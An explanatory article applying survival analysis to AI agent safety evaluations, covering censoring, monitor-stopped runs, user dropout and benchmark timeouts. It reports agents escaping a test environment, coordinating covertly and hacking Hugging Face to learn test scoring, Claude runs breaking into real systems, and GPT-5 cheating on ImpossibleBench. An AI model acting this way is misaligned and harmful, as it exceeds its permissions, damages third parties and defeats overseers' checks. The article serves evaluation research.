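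Mistakes may instead accumulate. An agent may write a faulty file in the first hour and build on it for the next three. How often this happens probably depends on the model. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that an early version of GPT-4 had repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1. In half of its failed runs, o1 had given up too soon. These samples show some of the ways runs fail, but not how the risk of failure changes during a run, and o1's failures came from harder tasks.

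Zhao proposes testing the same task at several lengths, by stopping it at different stages and running the agent repeatedly on each version. If the hazard is constant, an agent that completes the first quarter of a task 80% of the time should complete the whole task 41% of the time, provided that the quarters are equally long and difficult. An evaluator could also insert a mistake partway through some runs and compare them with unaltered runs. That would measure how much an early error raises the risk of failure later and how often the agent recovers from it.

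## Safety tests that count time to a first violation, from October 2025

METR's runs record whether an agent succeeded but not when it went wrong, so Zhao had to infer the hazard within a task from repeated runs. Safety tests can often measure it directly, because the log records the step at which an agent first broke a rule. In June 2025, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues proposed counting how many times a model can answer the same prompt before it gives an unsafe response (*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*). From October 2025, researchers applied the same idea to whole conversations and agent runs.

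### From a pass rate to a survival curve

Suppose two agents each break a rule in 30 of 100 runs, with a limit of 20 steps, so both have a pass rate of 70%. The first agent commits all its violations at the first step, and the second commits them at a steady pace over all 20. On five-step tasks, the first would still break the rule in 30% of runs, but the second would break it in only about 8%.

Pass rates are also hard to compare when runs have different step limits. Suppose 50 runs have a limit of 10 steps and another 50 have a limit of 20. In the first 10 steps, 10 runs from each half break a rule. Of the 40 remaining runs with the longer limit, 10 break a rule in the next 10 steps. Dividing the 30 violations by 100 runs gives 30%, which is too low for a 20-step run because half the runs could not go past step 10. Leaving out the 40 clean runs that reached the shorter limit gives 30 in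 60, or 50%, which is too high because the 10 violations under that limit are still counted.

The Kaplan-Meier curve, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier introduced in 1958, plots the step-by-step product from survival analysis. Here the chance of avoiding a violation is 80/100 for the first 10 steps and 30/40 for the next 10, so the chance of avoiding one for all 20 is 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%, and the estimated risk is 40%. This estimate is right only if the evaluator set the step limits without regard to how dangerous each run was.

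To study what raises or lowers the risk, an analyst can fit a discrete-time hazard model. The data have one row for each step of each run, ending at the first violation or when observation stops, and the model is

log(h/(1 − h)) = αₜ + β·X

Here h is the chance of a first violation at step t for a run that has had none so far, αₜ lets the risk differ by step, and X describes the conditions of the run. A run that breaks a rule at step seven contributes six rows without a violation, one row with a violation, and no rows for steps it never reached.

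### Pressure to abandon a correct answer

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applies these methods to 36,951 conversation turns from nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Each conversation starts with one of 700 questions on 39 academic subjects. A scripted user then challenges the answer up to eight times, with messages that range from "Are you sure?" to an insult or a false claim of expertise. The event is the model's first wrong answer. If the model answers correctly for all eight turns, the conversation is censored at that point.

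The analysis includes only conversations in which the model's initial answer was right. A weak model therefore contributes mostly questions it finds easy, while a strong one also contributes hard questions. The results measure how readily a model gives up a correct answer, not how often a conversation ends with a wrong one.

Li and colleagues compared Cox models with accelerated failure time models, in which each factor stretches or shrinks the time to failure. The two types ranked conversations by risk about equally well, but the accelerated models had about half the prediction error (0.18 against 0.34, where 0 is perfect). That advantage is doubtful because one accelerated model has an error of 0.000 at the eighth turn. An error that low is not credible when many conversations survive to the end and nobody can predict which ones will. The scoring may have counted censored conversations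 as failures at the last turn.

They also turned an accelerated model into a warning system. It raised an alert before the first wrong answer in 76% of the 88 test conversations that failed, and at some point in 19% of the 52 that did not. These percentages slightly understate how well it separates the two groups, because the conversations that never failed had all eight turns in which to trigger a false alert, while the others failed after 5.7 turns on average.

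### Does accumulated drift protect a conversation?

The study also measured semantic drift, which is how far the user's messages shift in meaning. An abrupt shift from one message to the next was associated with a much higher hazard, nearly five times as high for GPT-4o. Surprisingly, drift that had accumulated over the conversation was associated with a lower hazard. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt to it.

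Immortal time bias could produce the same result. A conversation that lasts eight turns has more time to accumulate drift than one that fails at the second turn. If an analyst assigned each conversation its final drift total from the start, high drift would look protective even if it had no effect.

The latest version of the paper does not do this in its Cox models. It defines accumulated drift at turn t as a running sum,

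D(t) = d₂ + d₃ + … + dₜ

where dₛ is the distance in meaning between message s and the one before it. When a conversation fails at turn five, the model compares it with the others that reached turn five, using each one's total up to that turn. This is the Mantel-Byar principle applied to a quantity that grows over time. It rules out classical immortal time as the explanation for the Cox result.

Immortal time bias could also affect the accelerated failure time models, which Li and colleagues present as confirmation that the effect is not a statistical artefact. Those models use one summary of drift per conversation to predict how long the conversation lasts. If the summary covers only the turns before failure, longer conversations have more drift by construction. The bias may then account for some or all of the estimated benefit, a time to failure 1.4 to 2.6 times as long.

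The Cox result could also come from selection. Suppose there are 100 fragile conversations and 100 sturdy ones, and at turn two half of each type gets a large jump in meaning and the other half gets a small one. The large jump makes 80% of fragile conversations and 20% of sturdy ones fail, while the small jump makes 20% of fragile conversations and no sturdy ones fail. At turn three, all the remaining conversations get the same message, and 40% of the fragile ones and 10% of the sturdy ones fail.

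| | Large jump at turn two | Small jump at turn two |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile conversations left after turn two | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Sturdy conversations left after turn two | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Failures at turn three | 8 of 50 (16%) | 21 of 90 (23%) |
| Failures by the end of turn three | 58 of 100 | 31 of 100 |

At turn three, the conversations with more accumulated drift have the lower hazard, although no model has adapted and the large jump nearly doubled the total number of failures. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) warn in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* that hazards can differ in this way because a treatment's earlier effects change who is left to compare. Assigning jumps at random and comparing total failures by a fixed turn, as in the last row, would avoid the problem.

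Two further points give reason to doubt that models adapt. The user's messages come from eight fixed templates, so differences in accumulated drift at a given turn probably reflect mostly which templates came earlier, and some templates may be more persuasive than others. The paper also states that conversations in the top quarter for accumulated drift fail earlier, after a median of 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 in the low-risk group. That contradicts the main finding unless the groups are actually quarters of predicted risk, which seems likely because the medians differ between statistical models.

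### Twenty chances to take the reward

*Time-to-Inconsistency* stops tracking a conversation when the model gives in to a user. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, the agent can end the run itself. The test imitates the marshmallow experiments on children's self-control. At each of 20 steps, the agent can take one marshmallow and end the run, or wait. If it waits through all 20, it gets two.

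The study ran eight models under 64 conditions, for 84,540 runs in total. The conditions varied the agent's assigned age, how much it was supposed to crave marshmallows, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before acting. All runs had the same limit and only 15 gave invalid results, so censoring was not a problem.

Agents took the reward early in 14,025 runs, or about 17%. The hazard was 6.2% at the first step and averaged about 0.7% per step after that. As with METR's tasks, a pooled curve like this can fall because it mixes agents with different risks. GPT-4o-mini took the reward early only about 15 times, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accounted for about a third of all cases, many of them near the start. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small had a second rise in risk towards the end, which the pooled curve does not show.

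The assigned age had the largest effect. Compared with an agent playing an adult, the odds of taking the reward at any given step were 8.65 times as high for an agent playing a child and 5.6 times as high for one playing an elderly person. If agents playing adults had a 0.2% chance of taking the reward at each step, about 4% of them would take it within 20 steps, compared with 29% of agents playing children. Requiring agents to question themselves before deciding raised the odds by 10%. Seeing other agents' choices barely changed how often they took the reward.

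The study also classified the reasons agents gave just before taking the reward. Impulse or craving accounted for 43% of the reasons in the first six steps but only 16% in the last six. By then, weighing costs and benefits was the most common reason, and fatigue had risen to 20%. Each agent gives in only once, so the early and late reasons come from different runs, and often from different models, and can't show that any one agent got tired. Impulse or craving accounted for 47% of Gemini's reasons, against 37% for all models, and Gemini tended to fail early, so some of the shift over time may only reflect which models were left.

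One of the reported averages also looks wrong. The study gives a median of about 17 steps to the early claims and a restricted mean of 16.47 steps over all runs. A restricted mean is the average time without the event up to a fixed limit, or the area under the survival curve up to that limit. The 82% of runs that never gave in account for at least 15.7 of those 16.47 steps. The runs that did give in therefore averaged fewer than five steps, so their median cannot be about 17.

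The agents knew how long they had to wait, and Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, points out that an agent's hazard may depend on how many attempts it has left. The curve's estimates are still valid for 20 steps, but an evaluator cannot extend them to 40 without knowing how the agent would respond to the longer wait.

### Delays that had not ended when the data did

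Time to an event matters for safeguards as well as for agents. An agent can save an answer it has worked out and reuse it later. When the underlying facts change, the saved answer becomes wrong, and the agent needs some way to detect this. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, October 2026) measured how long several detection rules take to retire an outdated answer.

The study simulated 150 streams of 200,000 questions using recorded answers from five open models, and edited the facts along the way. Two of the rules for retiring memories imitate existing memory systems, ExpeL and ACE, which count a memory's successes and failures. The delay is the number of times the agent uses a stale memory before the rule retires it. Many stale memories were still in use when the stream ended, so their delays are censored.

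For example, suppose a rule retires two of ten stale memories after 100 uses. The other eight are still in service when the stream ends, six after 200 uses and two after 1,000. Treating the uses so far as the full delay for those eight gives a mean delay of 340 uses across all ten. The Kaplan-Meier curve falls to 80% after 100 uses and stays there, so the restricted mean up to 1,000 uses is 100 + 0.8 × 900, or 820.

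In the study, the restricted means have a limit of 10,000 uses.

| Rule | Stale memories | Still in use at the end | Mean delay, open cases at their length so far | Restricted mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL-style | 1,954 | 64% | 363 | 3,014 |
| ACE-style | 1,865 | 54% | 366 | 2,569 |

Accounting for the open cases correctly makes the estimated delays seven to eight times longer. The correction hardly changes the result for a faster detector, which gives failures more weight according to how often healthy and stale memories each fail. This detector left only 6% of its cases open, and its restricted mean was 76 uses. The simple average understates delays most for the slowest rules because they leave the most cases open.

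The corrected means depend heavily on the few memories with long follow-up. The median delays are 375 and 211 uses, so the large means come from memories that the counters almost never retire. The method also assumes that memories with short follow-up would have lasted as long as the others. This may not hold, because memories for popular questions collect uses faster, and stale answers to popular questions may fail more or less often than stale answers to rare ones.

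A fair comparison must also test every rule on the same memories. With the counters, the agent may rely on nearly every memory, while the faster detector is paired with a procedure that tests memories first. Zhou and colleagues therefore replayed one set of memories under every rule. Of the 221 that went stale, at least one rule had already retired 65. Among the other 156, the restricted mean was about 60 times longer for the counters than for the faster detector. Keeping only memories that survived under every rule could have biased this ratio, but it barely changed when they restored the 65 and gave each early retirement a delay of zero.

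### Runs stopped by a monitor

A monitor stops a run because of what the agent is doing, so the stop is related to the outcome, unlike the end of a stream after 200,000 questions, which ends follow-up for every memory at a point fixed in advance.

Suppose an evaluator launches 1,000 runs, of which 100 are risky. If nobody intervened, 80 of the risky runs would end in a violation, and none of the 900 safe runs would. The monitor stops 60 of the risky runs and, by mistake, 90 of the safe ones, all before any violation. Among the risky runs, it is no more likely to stop those that would have ended in a violation than those that would not.

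| | Launched | Stopped | Completed | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 100 | 60 | 40 | 32 |
| Safe | 900 | 90 | 810 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 850 | 32 |

The violation rate is 3.8% of completed runs and 3.2% of launched runs. With no monitor it would be 8%.

The 3.2%, which treats a stop as a competing event, is the right figure for a company that will run this agent with this monitor. The 8% describes what the agent would do without the monitor, which matters to someone deciding how much depends on the monitor working. Young and colleagues call the first kind of figure the risk without elimination of the competing event, and the second the risk with elimination. The 3.8%, like the success rate among finished runs, measures neither the agent alone nor the agent with its monitor.

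Mixing up these estimands can reverse a comparison. Suppose a second agent, without the monitor, would have 75 risky runs and break the rule in 60 of them, which is only 6% of launched runs. If the monitor stops only 15 of the risky runs, 48 violations remain, or 4.8% of launched runs. The second agent is then safer than the first without the monitor, but less safe with it.

Bouke gives a formula for how a monitor changes the risk over repeated attempts. If each attempt has the same chances of ending in a violation (e), an approved completion (s), a voluntary stop by the agent (g) or a stop by the monitor (d), the chance of a violation within K attempts is

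F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K], where h = e + s + g + d

For example, if e is 1%, s is 4% and the agent never stops by itself, 12.8% of runs have a violation within 20 attempts. A monitor that stops 5% of the runs still going at each attempt lowers this to 8.8%. The agent's chance of a violation at each attempt is still 1%, so publishing only the final rate would make the agent itself seem to have improved.

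The run continues when a monitor only records what happens, or when a control blocks one forbidden action but lets the agent try something else, so neither is a competing event. In a study Bouke cites, one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. An evaluator who logged only completed actions would have missed half of the runs with an attempt.

Voluntary stops also compete with violations, because an agent that stops can't go on to commit one. In ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that agents can pass only by cheating, giving GPT-5 the option to flag a task for a person cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%, a large practical benefit. But the benchmark did not record flagging as a separate outcome, so, as Bouke notes, the totals can't show whether the option also changed how often the model tried to cheat before stopping.

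Few published tests record enough to separate these outcomes. Bouke audited 102 agent safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026. Eighty-seven recorded violations of some kind, but only 26 treated a safe stop as a separate outcome, and 79 did not distinguish running out of budget from failure. None published all the data needed to estimate every hazard in the formula.

### Recovering the risk without the monitor

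Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights can sometimes recover the 8% from the monitored runs. *Nonparametric Efficient Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Competing Risks* (2026) credits Robins and Finkelstein with showing in 2000 that such weights can correct for informative censoring. In the example, a risky run had a 40% chance of not being stopped, so each of the 40 completed risky runs gets a weight of 1/0.4, or 2.5. Those runs then count as 100, and their 32 violations count as 80. Each completed safe run gets a weight of 1/0.9, so together they count as the original 900 safe runs. The weighted rate is 80 in 1,000, or 8%.

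As with the lung cancer patients, weighting works only if the records include what caused the censoring. Without a record of which runs were risky, the estimate stays at 3.8%. Weighting also fails if the monitor stops risky runs based on signs of an imminent violation that the log doesn't record. The completed risky runs would then be less dangerous than the stopped ones, and the weighted rate would be too low.

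If the monitor stops every risky run, no method can recover the 8% from these logs. The completed runs include no violations and no risky runs that could be weighted more heavily. The logs would be the same whether all 100 risky runs would have ended in a violation or none would have.

Stopping nearly all of the risky runs is almost as bad. If two get through, each has a weight of 50. The estimate is then 10% if both end in a violation, 5% if one does and 0% if neither does. It averages 8% over many repetitions, but no single test can give 8%.

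Monitors may be approaching that point in some settings. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes one that detected 94.7% of violations in its test scenarios, with an average advance warning of 3.7 steps. If a monitor like that stopped every run it flagged, about one in 19 of the violations would still occur. The agent's logs would then contain few violations, so an evaluator would have little data for estimating what happens when the monitor fails.

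The uncertainty from large weights is easier to control when evaluators decide in advance how long to observe each case. Davidov and colleagues set a limit on the number of responses for each prompt before sampling, so they know the exact probability of reaching each response. They cannot change the limit after seeing the responses, because stopping would then depend on the outcome. Even with known probabilities, their guarantee weakens as the largest weight grows. With 10,000 calibration prompts and 95% confidence, a method that aims to be right for 90% of new prompts is guaranteed to be right for about 84% if the largest weight is 2, but only about 65% if it is 10.

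### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Companies also stop AI work because of what their models have done. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then halted some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding successful behaviour, stayed on hold after that, while smaller ones continued. Anthropic also paused some advanced training over similar concerns, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

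TechSpot reports that OpenAI also paused research in which its frontier models could run code or reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that the company assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, and put the strictest controls on cybersecurity work and on its Astra models. A pause that halts every run on the same day, however each is going, is fairly close to a fixed end of observation. Letting work resume according to its danger departs from this because it changes the mix of runs in later logs.

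Suppose a company has 1,000 workloads. Two hundred have internet access and a 5% chance of an incident each month, and the other 800 have a 0.5% chance. The company should expect 14 incidents a month, a rate of 1.4%. If it pauses 160 of the workloads with internet access, it should expect six incidents a month among the remaining 840, a rate of 0.7%. The pause makes the company safer, but the lower rate is not evidence that its models behave better.

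Weighting by type of work could correct this comparison, since 40 of the workloads with internet access are still running. The correction would be less reliable if OpenAI had let only the safest of these workloads resume, and it would not work for a type of work that remained entirely on hold. OpenAI was strengthening its isolation and monitoring at the same time, so even a well-weighted comparison of incident rates before and after the pause would mix the effect of those safeguards with any change in the models.

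## Estimates from users and deployments that last, 2026

Evaluators can count the runs they launch, but customers decide how long to keep using a released agent, so usage data mostly describe the customers who stayed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and agents, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Experienced users in this study gave the agent more freedom than new users. They may have learned to trust it, or the people who never trusted it may have stopped using it.

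### Who reaches the 750th session

Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns, each of which ends when Claude Code finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, exceeded by one turn in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled, and Anthropic suggests that the newcomers were one reason. If 0.2% of existing users' turns last over 45 minutes and newcomers double the number of turns without adding any that long, the share falls to 0.1% even though no existing user has become more cautious.

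By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as users gradually coming to trust the agent, so that they stop checking every step and watch for trouble instead.

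These figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. So even if nobody had quit, the figure for 750 sessions would describe only very heavy users, who may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

Quitting can produce the same pattern. Here 1,000 people start using an agent, and none of them ever changes their habits.

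| Habit | New users | Sessions with automatic approval | Share who stay | Remaining users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often approve automatically | 300 | 50% | 80% | 240 |
| Rarely approve automatically | 700 | 10% | 20% | 140 |
| All | 1,000 | 22% at first, 35% among those who stay | 38% | 380 |

For the average to reach 40% in this example, the first group would have to be seven times as likely to stay as the second. If instead 200 people always approve automatically and 800 never do, the average starts at 20%, and the 200 need to be only 2.7 times as likely to stay for it to reach 40%. Departures could therefore explain anything from a small part of Anthropic's result to all of it, depending on how much new users differ from one another and how strongly those differences predict who leaves.

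Anthropic (2026) studied a week of conversations from February in a March report on learning curves. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap was about three points within the same kind of task, and four after further controls such as country and model. Anthropic thinks people may be learning by doing, but notes that its data don't include people who signed up a year ago and have since left.

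Comparing people on the same task doesn't solve this. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed 80% of the time on some task and the other half 60%, for an average of 70%. If 60% of the more successful half stay and only 20% of the others do, the remaining users average 75%, which is five points higher even though no one has learned anything.

### Following users from their first session

A simple check is to look up how the remaining users behaved when they were new. The difference between experienced and new users then splits into two parts:

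experienced average − average of all new users = (change among those who stayed) + (stayers' starting average − average of all new users)

In the 1,000-user example, the 380 who stayed already averaged 35% in their first sessions, so the 13-point difference comes entirely from which users stayed. If each of the 380 had also raised their rate by five points, the difference would be 18 points, of which five would reflect a change in behaviour.

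The check needs many sessions from each person. A later Anthropic analysis of Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 each, which is too few to show how individuals changed.

Comparing each user with their own earlier behavior removes differences that existed at the start, but users may also leave because of how they have changed. Suppose 100 users each approve automatically in 20% of sessions. Half get good results and raise their rate to 40%. The agent ruins a piece of work for each of the others, who lower their rate to zero and soon quit. A comparison limited to the remaining users would show the rate doubling, even though the average across all 100 did not change.

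To catch this, an analyst has to follow everyone from their first session and record when each person leaves and what they were doing just before. Drug researchers call this a new-user design, and later studies of hormone therapy used it to avoid missing the women it had harmed early on. The analyst can then apply inverse-probability-of-censoring weights so that the remaining users also represent similar people who left. The weighted figure estimates how often people would approve automatically if nobody quit. A company that wants to predict how much unsupervised work a group of new customers will generate needs a different estimand, which counts those who quit as zero. In the 1,000-user example, this is 13% per original user, down from 22%.

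A new-user design still confounds users' experience with calendar time. Claude Code improved during the study, so someone in their fifth month was also using a better product than in their first. Comparing people who signed up in different months helps only partly. Sign-up date plus time as a customer equals the current date, so no dataset can fully separate steady trends in all three.

Late entry also complicates these estimates, because companies often start logging when they already have customers. Suppose half of all new users quit in their first month. A company starts a log in June with 100 people who have just signed up and 100 who joined in January and are still there. During June, 50 of the new users quit. An analyst who treats all 200 as observed since they joined will calculate that 50 in 200, or 25%, quit in their first month. This estimate is too low because the log includes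 only those January users who stayed past their first month.

The correction adds the January users to the set at risk only from their sixth month, when the log first covers them. This gives the correct first-month risk of 50 in 100. It assumes people who joined in January are as likely to quit in their sixth month as the June newcomers will be in theirs, which may not hold if the product has changed. Anthropic avoided late entry by including only people who signed up after a fixed date, but as a result its sample had no user with more than five months' experience.

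### METR's developers who would not work without AI

Selection can also happen before a study begins. In the first half of 2025, METR ran an experiment in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. It started a second round in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers relied on agents, and some no longer wanted to work without them. METR (2026) reported these results:

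| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of them who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers a speed-up likely but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of its size. More developers than before declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

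Random assignment can't fix this, because developers chose which tasks to submit before METR assigned them. Suppose 100 tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The average saving is 26%. If developers hold back 20 of the tasks where AI saves 50%, the experiment will measure an average saving of 20%, which is correct for the tasks they submitted but too low for their work as a whole.

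Unfinished tasks are a more serious problem for the experiment because they drop out after assignment. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if METR had banned AI for it, and one completed none of those tasks. For example, if each group has ten tasks, five that take two hours without AI and five that take ten hours, and AI cuts every time by 20%, the averages should be 6 hours without AI and 4.8 with it. If developers abandon one of the long tasks when they can't use AI, the average without it falls to 5.6 hours and the saving appears to be only 14%.

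METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gains. That seems right for time saved on a given task, but it is less clear for the value of the work, since some developers said they chose different kinds of task when they had agents and that the quality of the result differed. Several also struggled to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

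Comparing +19% with −18% also means comparing the whole original group with the ten developers who agreed to come back. A fairer baseline would be those ten developers' own results from early 2025.

METR is considering several new designs. Giving developers fixed tasks would stop them from withholding tasks, though those who refuse to work without AI would still not take part. Assigning each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none would deter even more developers. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade some to work without AI.

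A survey avoids the selection problem that arises when a study requires people to give up AI, but respondents may misjudge their own gains. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents estimated AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR doubts the size of these gains. Its own staff, who knew about earlier gaps between perceived and measured productivity, gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup.

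### Withdrawn products and models that passed their tests

Products, like users, can drop out of the data. Suppose ten agent products are equally popular, and eight of them cause one serious incident a month while the other two cause 11 each. The average is three. If the companies withdraw the two worst products, a survey of the remaining eight will find an average of one. That lower figure is useful to someone choosing among today's products, but it greatly understates the risk of adopting a newly launched one.

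The main model behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an internal OpenAI research model, similarly became unavailable for testing. According to OpenAI (2026), the company never meant to release the model, and after the break-in it deactivated the model and cut off researchers' access. Outside investigators had its transcripts but could not run it again. Tests of the models that remain available will provide little evidence of how often development produces one like it.

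Released models are also a selected group, because they have passed their developers' tests. Suppose a company trains 100 models, 20 of which would cause a serious incident if released. Its tests stop 15 of those 20 and, by mistake, 20 of the 80 safe ones. Five of the 65 models it releases are dangerous, or about 8%, compared with 20% of those it trained. The company also can't learn from its deployments that it held back 20 safe models, because nobody used them.

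Passing such tests can be weak evidence of safety. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal misbehaviour as severe as it later found in its models' cybersecurity tests. But the cybersecurity tests ran without the safeguards in its released products, so incidents during them may overstate the danger to customers.

### Incident lists and their denominators

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) emphasises using incident reports to find causes. Calculating an incident rate also requires a count of everything that was at risk. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Twenty-four come from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on how much each company publishes, so they don't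 show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR chose another 18 cases from its own tests because they were the most interesting of a much larger number.

None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list, just as planes with fatal damage were missing from Wald's records. METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or report.

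After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six were attempts at the same test, whose fictional target shared its name with a real company, so those four are not independent events.

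The search had missed a set of runs with internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident there. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is one in 69 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower than one in 23,500. The difference comes almost entirely from the denominator, because the larger set includes many non-cyber tests and training runs, and an agent with no internet connection can't break into anything online. Adding such runs lowers the rate the same way immortal time does. The most useful denominator would be the number of cybersecurity runs that actually had an open internet connection.

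Dates of discovery can also be misleading. Three incidents came to light in July because Anthropic had started looking, while the fourth had happened in January. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, so a count based on victims' reports would have missed their incidents.

Researchers can recreate the conditions of an incident to estimate how often a model acts harmfully under them. In a simulated version of one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. To estimate the rate across all runs, an analyst has to multiply these figures by the share of runs that meet such conditions. If one run in 100,000 met them, an 80% rate would mean 0.8 harmful runs per 100,000. Anthropic cautions that behaviour in a simulation may not carry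 over to real systems.

Repeated runs also changed the interpretation of another incident, in which an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. Anthropic at first saw this as a hopeful sign about newer models, but when researchers restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

### Estimating a rate from the Hugging Face break-in

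In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether they can exploit a specified software flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

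The number of events depends on whether one counts breaches or individual agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system", and OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) records one breach by one agent. Counting individual agents gives 700. If OpenAI launched 30,000, that would be 2.3%, but the 700 did not act independently. They recruited each other through the message board, so a small early change, such as no agent finding the board, might have reduced the number to almost none.

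The share of agents on the board that joined the attack also depends on the denominator. Of the 1,200 agents, 700 joined, or 58%. But Wijk and colleagues found that among the 533 agents active on the board as the attack took off, more than 90% quickly joined. The lower figure probably includes agents whose runs ended before the attack began, so they could not have joined it.

Even the 90% figure covers only agents that had found the board. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, most of which it had selected by searching for contact with the board. The transcripts are good evidence of how agents behaved after finding it, but they can't show how many others tried something similar alone. The investigation's scope did not include whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

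There is reason to think it did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to a training run on 12 May, and says that an internal team noticed such activity later that month. It also describes unusual conditions in July. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one the models had solved before. In a later test, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when agents ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. A rate from July would not apply to a test with solvable tasks, let alone to ordinary customers.

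One incident is enough to disprove a claim that agents can't find unknown security flaws and coordinate an attack, but it is a poor basis for estimating a rate, even with perfect records. If OpenAI had run 100 comparable batches of tests and one had led to a break-in, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The estimate would also be too high on average if analysts calculated the rate only for companies that had already had an incident.

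The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search a company's training data for similar incidents and count them. That would help measure past incidents, while a log that follows every agent from launch, as a medical cohort study follows patients, would let investigators calculate the rate of future ones. Comparisons over time will still be difficult because monitoring has changed. OpenAI did not run its monitors of agents' reasoning on the July tests but now requires them for all tool-using tests of its most capable models, so it may record more incidents in the coming years even if its agents cause fewer.

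## Crashed, timed-out and repeated runs in benchmark scores, 2026

Unlike many people who count incidents, evaluators who run benchmarks usually know how many runs they launched. They still have to decide how to score runs that crashed or timed out, and whether to repeat them. These decisions can change a score by more than the gap between two competing agents.

### Timeouts and lost runs on Terminal-Bench

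The November 2026 study *Benchmarks as Software* examined how runs end on Terminal-Bench 2.1. This analysis excluded the roughly 27% of runs that ended in infrastructure failures and kept only those that passed, finished with a wrong answer or timed out.

More than half of the failed runs had timed out. The share ranged from 18% under Google's harness, Gemini CLI, to 68% under Anthropic's Claude Code. The weakest agents ran out of time more often than they submitted a wrong answer. Of the timed-out runs that Terminal-Bench grades, 11.8% pass, so an evaluator who marked every timeout as a failure without checking would miss those successes.

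The study then gave some of the agents up to 32 times the original time limit. At the normal limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with OpenAI's own harness, Codex, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. With more time that gap closed, and a 30-point gap for GPT 5.4 mini shrank to five. Terminus-2 had mostly made the models slower, which lowers scores under a short limit just as lower capability would. More time helped small open models such as Qwen 3.5 9B less. They solved more tasks as the limit rose, but levelled off well below the leaders.

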